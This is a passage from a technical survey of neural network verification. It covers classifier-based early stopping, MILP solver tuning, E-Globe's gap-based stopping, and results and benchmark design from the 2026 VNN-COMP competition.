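| Small convolutional (MNIST) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 979 | 969 |
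| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | 50.5 | 7.6 | 210 | 207 |
| Marabou (CIFAR-10) | 51.7 | 2.5 | 193 | 192 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14.6 | 4.5 | 421 | 421 |

Across all eleven benchmarks, α,β-CROWN lost 17 of its 5,785 solved instances and saved 78% of its total running time. Ten of the 17 losses came from the small convolutional network, where only one of 980 instances had timed out, so the classifier had almost no time-outs to learn from.

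The time savings do not account for the time spent on training. Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on recorded runs. They trained each classifier on four fifths of the instances for the same benchmark and verifier, after running all of those instances to completion or to the full time limit. The method is therefore most useful when someone has many more instances to check on the same network. A simpler rule, such as stopping when the bound has not moved for a while, could stop too early. In the Gurobi log shown earlier, the lower bound stayed at 0 for the first eight seconds of a search that finished in 27 seconds.

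Stopping early can help prove more only if the verifier spends the saved time on other instances or on another method. Kaulen and colleagues did not test what this would achieve. They record each stopped run as "unknown", so a verifier that will use the lower bound later should save it before stopping.

### Tuning the solver

A MILP solver has many settings that affect how quickly its bound rises, including the order of splits and how much effort goes into cuts and heuristics. No choice of settings is best for every instance. A setting that makes the solver 500 times faster on one verification instance can make it time out on another.

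Liao and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they changed the order in which Gurobi splits its variables. With 60 binary ReLUs on one CIFAR-10 image, Gurobi took 306 seconds with its own order, which adapts to each branch. A fixed order based on the FSB score took 281 seconds. A fixed order based on the solution-aware score, which had selected those 60 ReLUs, took 971 seconds and gave a worse bound. That score is accurate for the relaxed solution at the root, but other branches have different solutions.

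Solver settings affect the speed of the search but not the validity of the bound, apart from rounding errors. A verifier can therefore run two settings side by side and keep the higher bound. If the two runs share the processor equally, reaching a given bound takes about twice as long as with the better setting alone. This may be worthwhile if the worse setting could take hundreds of times as long.

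Tuning is not always necessary for good results. According to Ladner and colleagues, NeuralSAT came fourth in the 2026 verification competition, and its developers say it needs no parameter tuning.

### Stopping at a stated gap

A verifier can also limit its work by stopping when the two bounds are close enough. The verifier in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) stops when U − L is at most a chosen tolerance g, or as soon as L is positive or U is negative.

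If U is greater than g when the gap reaches g, L is positive and the property holds. If U lies between 0 and g, the run can end undecided. In the two-ReLU example, the root has L = −0.25 and U = 0.25, so a tolerance of 0.5 would stop the search there without a proof. A tolerance of 0.2 would be small enough, because U can never be lower than the true minimum of 0.25.

A small gap needs a good upper bound as well as a good lower one. E-Globe gets its lower bounds from β-CROWN and its upper bounds from a nonlinear program. It writes each unstable ReLU as

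z = p − q, y = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0.

This is Fischetti and Jo's encoding with the equation pq = 0 replacing the binary variable. Every solution corresponds to a real run of the network, so its value is an upper bound on the minimum. A local solver can find a good solution quickly but cannot guarantee that it is the best. In practice, the solver allows pq to be slightly above zero, so a verifier should run the network on the resulting input.

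On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 0.01, the nonlinear program's upper bounds were on average 0.0005 above the true minimum, compared with 0.17 for a standard gradient attack. With a radius of 0.03, the average gaps were 0.003 and 0.204. The attack took about 0.002 seconds, while the nonlinear program could take up to 30 seconds. Every input the attack tries gives a valid upper bound, although Li and colleagues say that it gives none when it finds no counterexample.

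When a property is true, better upper bounds help only indirectly, by showing which ReLUs are active near the minimum. E-Globe favours splits that match this pattern. On one instance, its lower bound rose faster than with FSB alone, most clearly after about 200 rounds of splitting.

Li and colleagues report speedups of two to three orders of magnitude over an exact MILP, depending on the tolerance. They based this on one instance, which took the MILP more than 2,000 seconds to solve exactly, and tolerances from 0.01 to 1. Gurobi can also stop at a chosen gap, so a fairer test would give both methods the same tolerance. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 or 256 ReLUs each.

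The published algorithm also contains an error in how it updates the overall lower bound. It takes the maximum of the old bound and the two children's bounds, but it should take the minimum over the open subproblems. With the published rule, splitting the first ReLU in the two-ReLU network would give a lower bound of 1.25, although the true minimum is 0.25. The error may be only a misprint, since the accompanying explanation says that the update uses all remaining subproblems.

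### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition compares tools under fixed limits on time and hardware. The sixth edition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest edition, held in July 2026, had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The limits for the 3,373 instances in the regular track total 132 hours, an average of 141 seconds each. They range from about 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for an image network with 138 million parameters. The rules give no bonus for speed, so a proof scores the same whenever it finishes within the limit.

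Teams choose among Amazon cloud machines that cost the same. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual CPUs and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The other three ran on one with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU.

α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it combines bound propagation and MILP solving with branch and bound on a GPU. The tool in ninth place, SuperSimple, only runs an attack and then bound propagation, without any splitting. It still finished ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier that solves its linear programs with GLPK. The places also depend on how many benchmarks each tool entered, and SuperSimple entered all of them while nnenum entered 12.

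The final rankings do not show what share of the instances remains unsolved, because the tool with the most points on each benchmark gets a score of 100 even if it solved only a few instances. Ladner and colleagues give time-out rates for the networks behind one new benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 image properties, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994, or 5%. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

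These networks were trained to be verifiable. On the six hard networks that Liao and colleagues tested, most of which had no such training, α,β-CROWN left 20% to 58% of the images undecided with twice the time. Liao and colleagues describe the competition's recent instances as rather easy, since tools can solve them within tens of seconds. They wrote this before the 2026 edition, but the average time limit is still short, and a method such as partial MILP often needs minutes.

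Some of the competition's benchmarks also filter out easy instances. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks removed images that simple bound propagation could verify, and the vision transformer benchmark also excludes images on which an attack succeeds. Relusplitter makes old instances harder by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. Its proposers argue that many existing instances are either too easy or too hard to distinguish between current tools. The competition is therefore a good guide to what tools can prove in a few minutes on a selected mixture of problems, but a weaker one to hard instances with long deadlines.

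Even a 5% time-out rate can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks used for the new benchmark differ mainly in width. The narrower one is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the test images and the wider one on between 60.3% and 74.6%, so either could be more robust.
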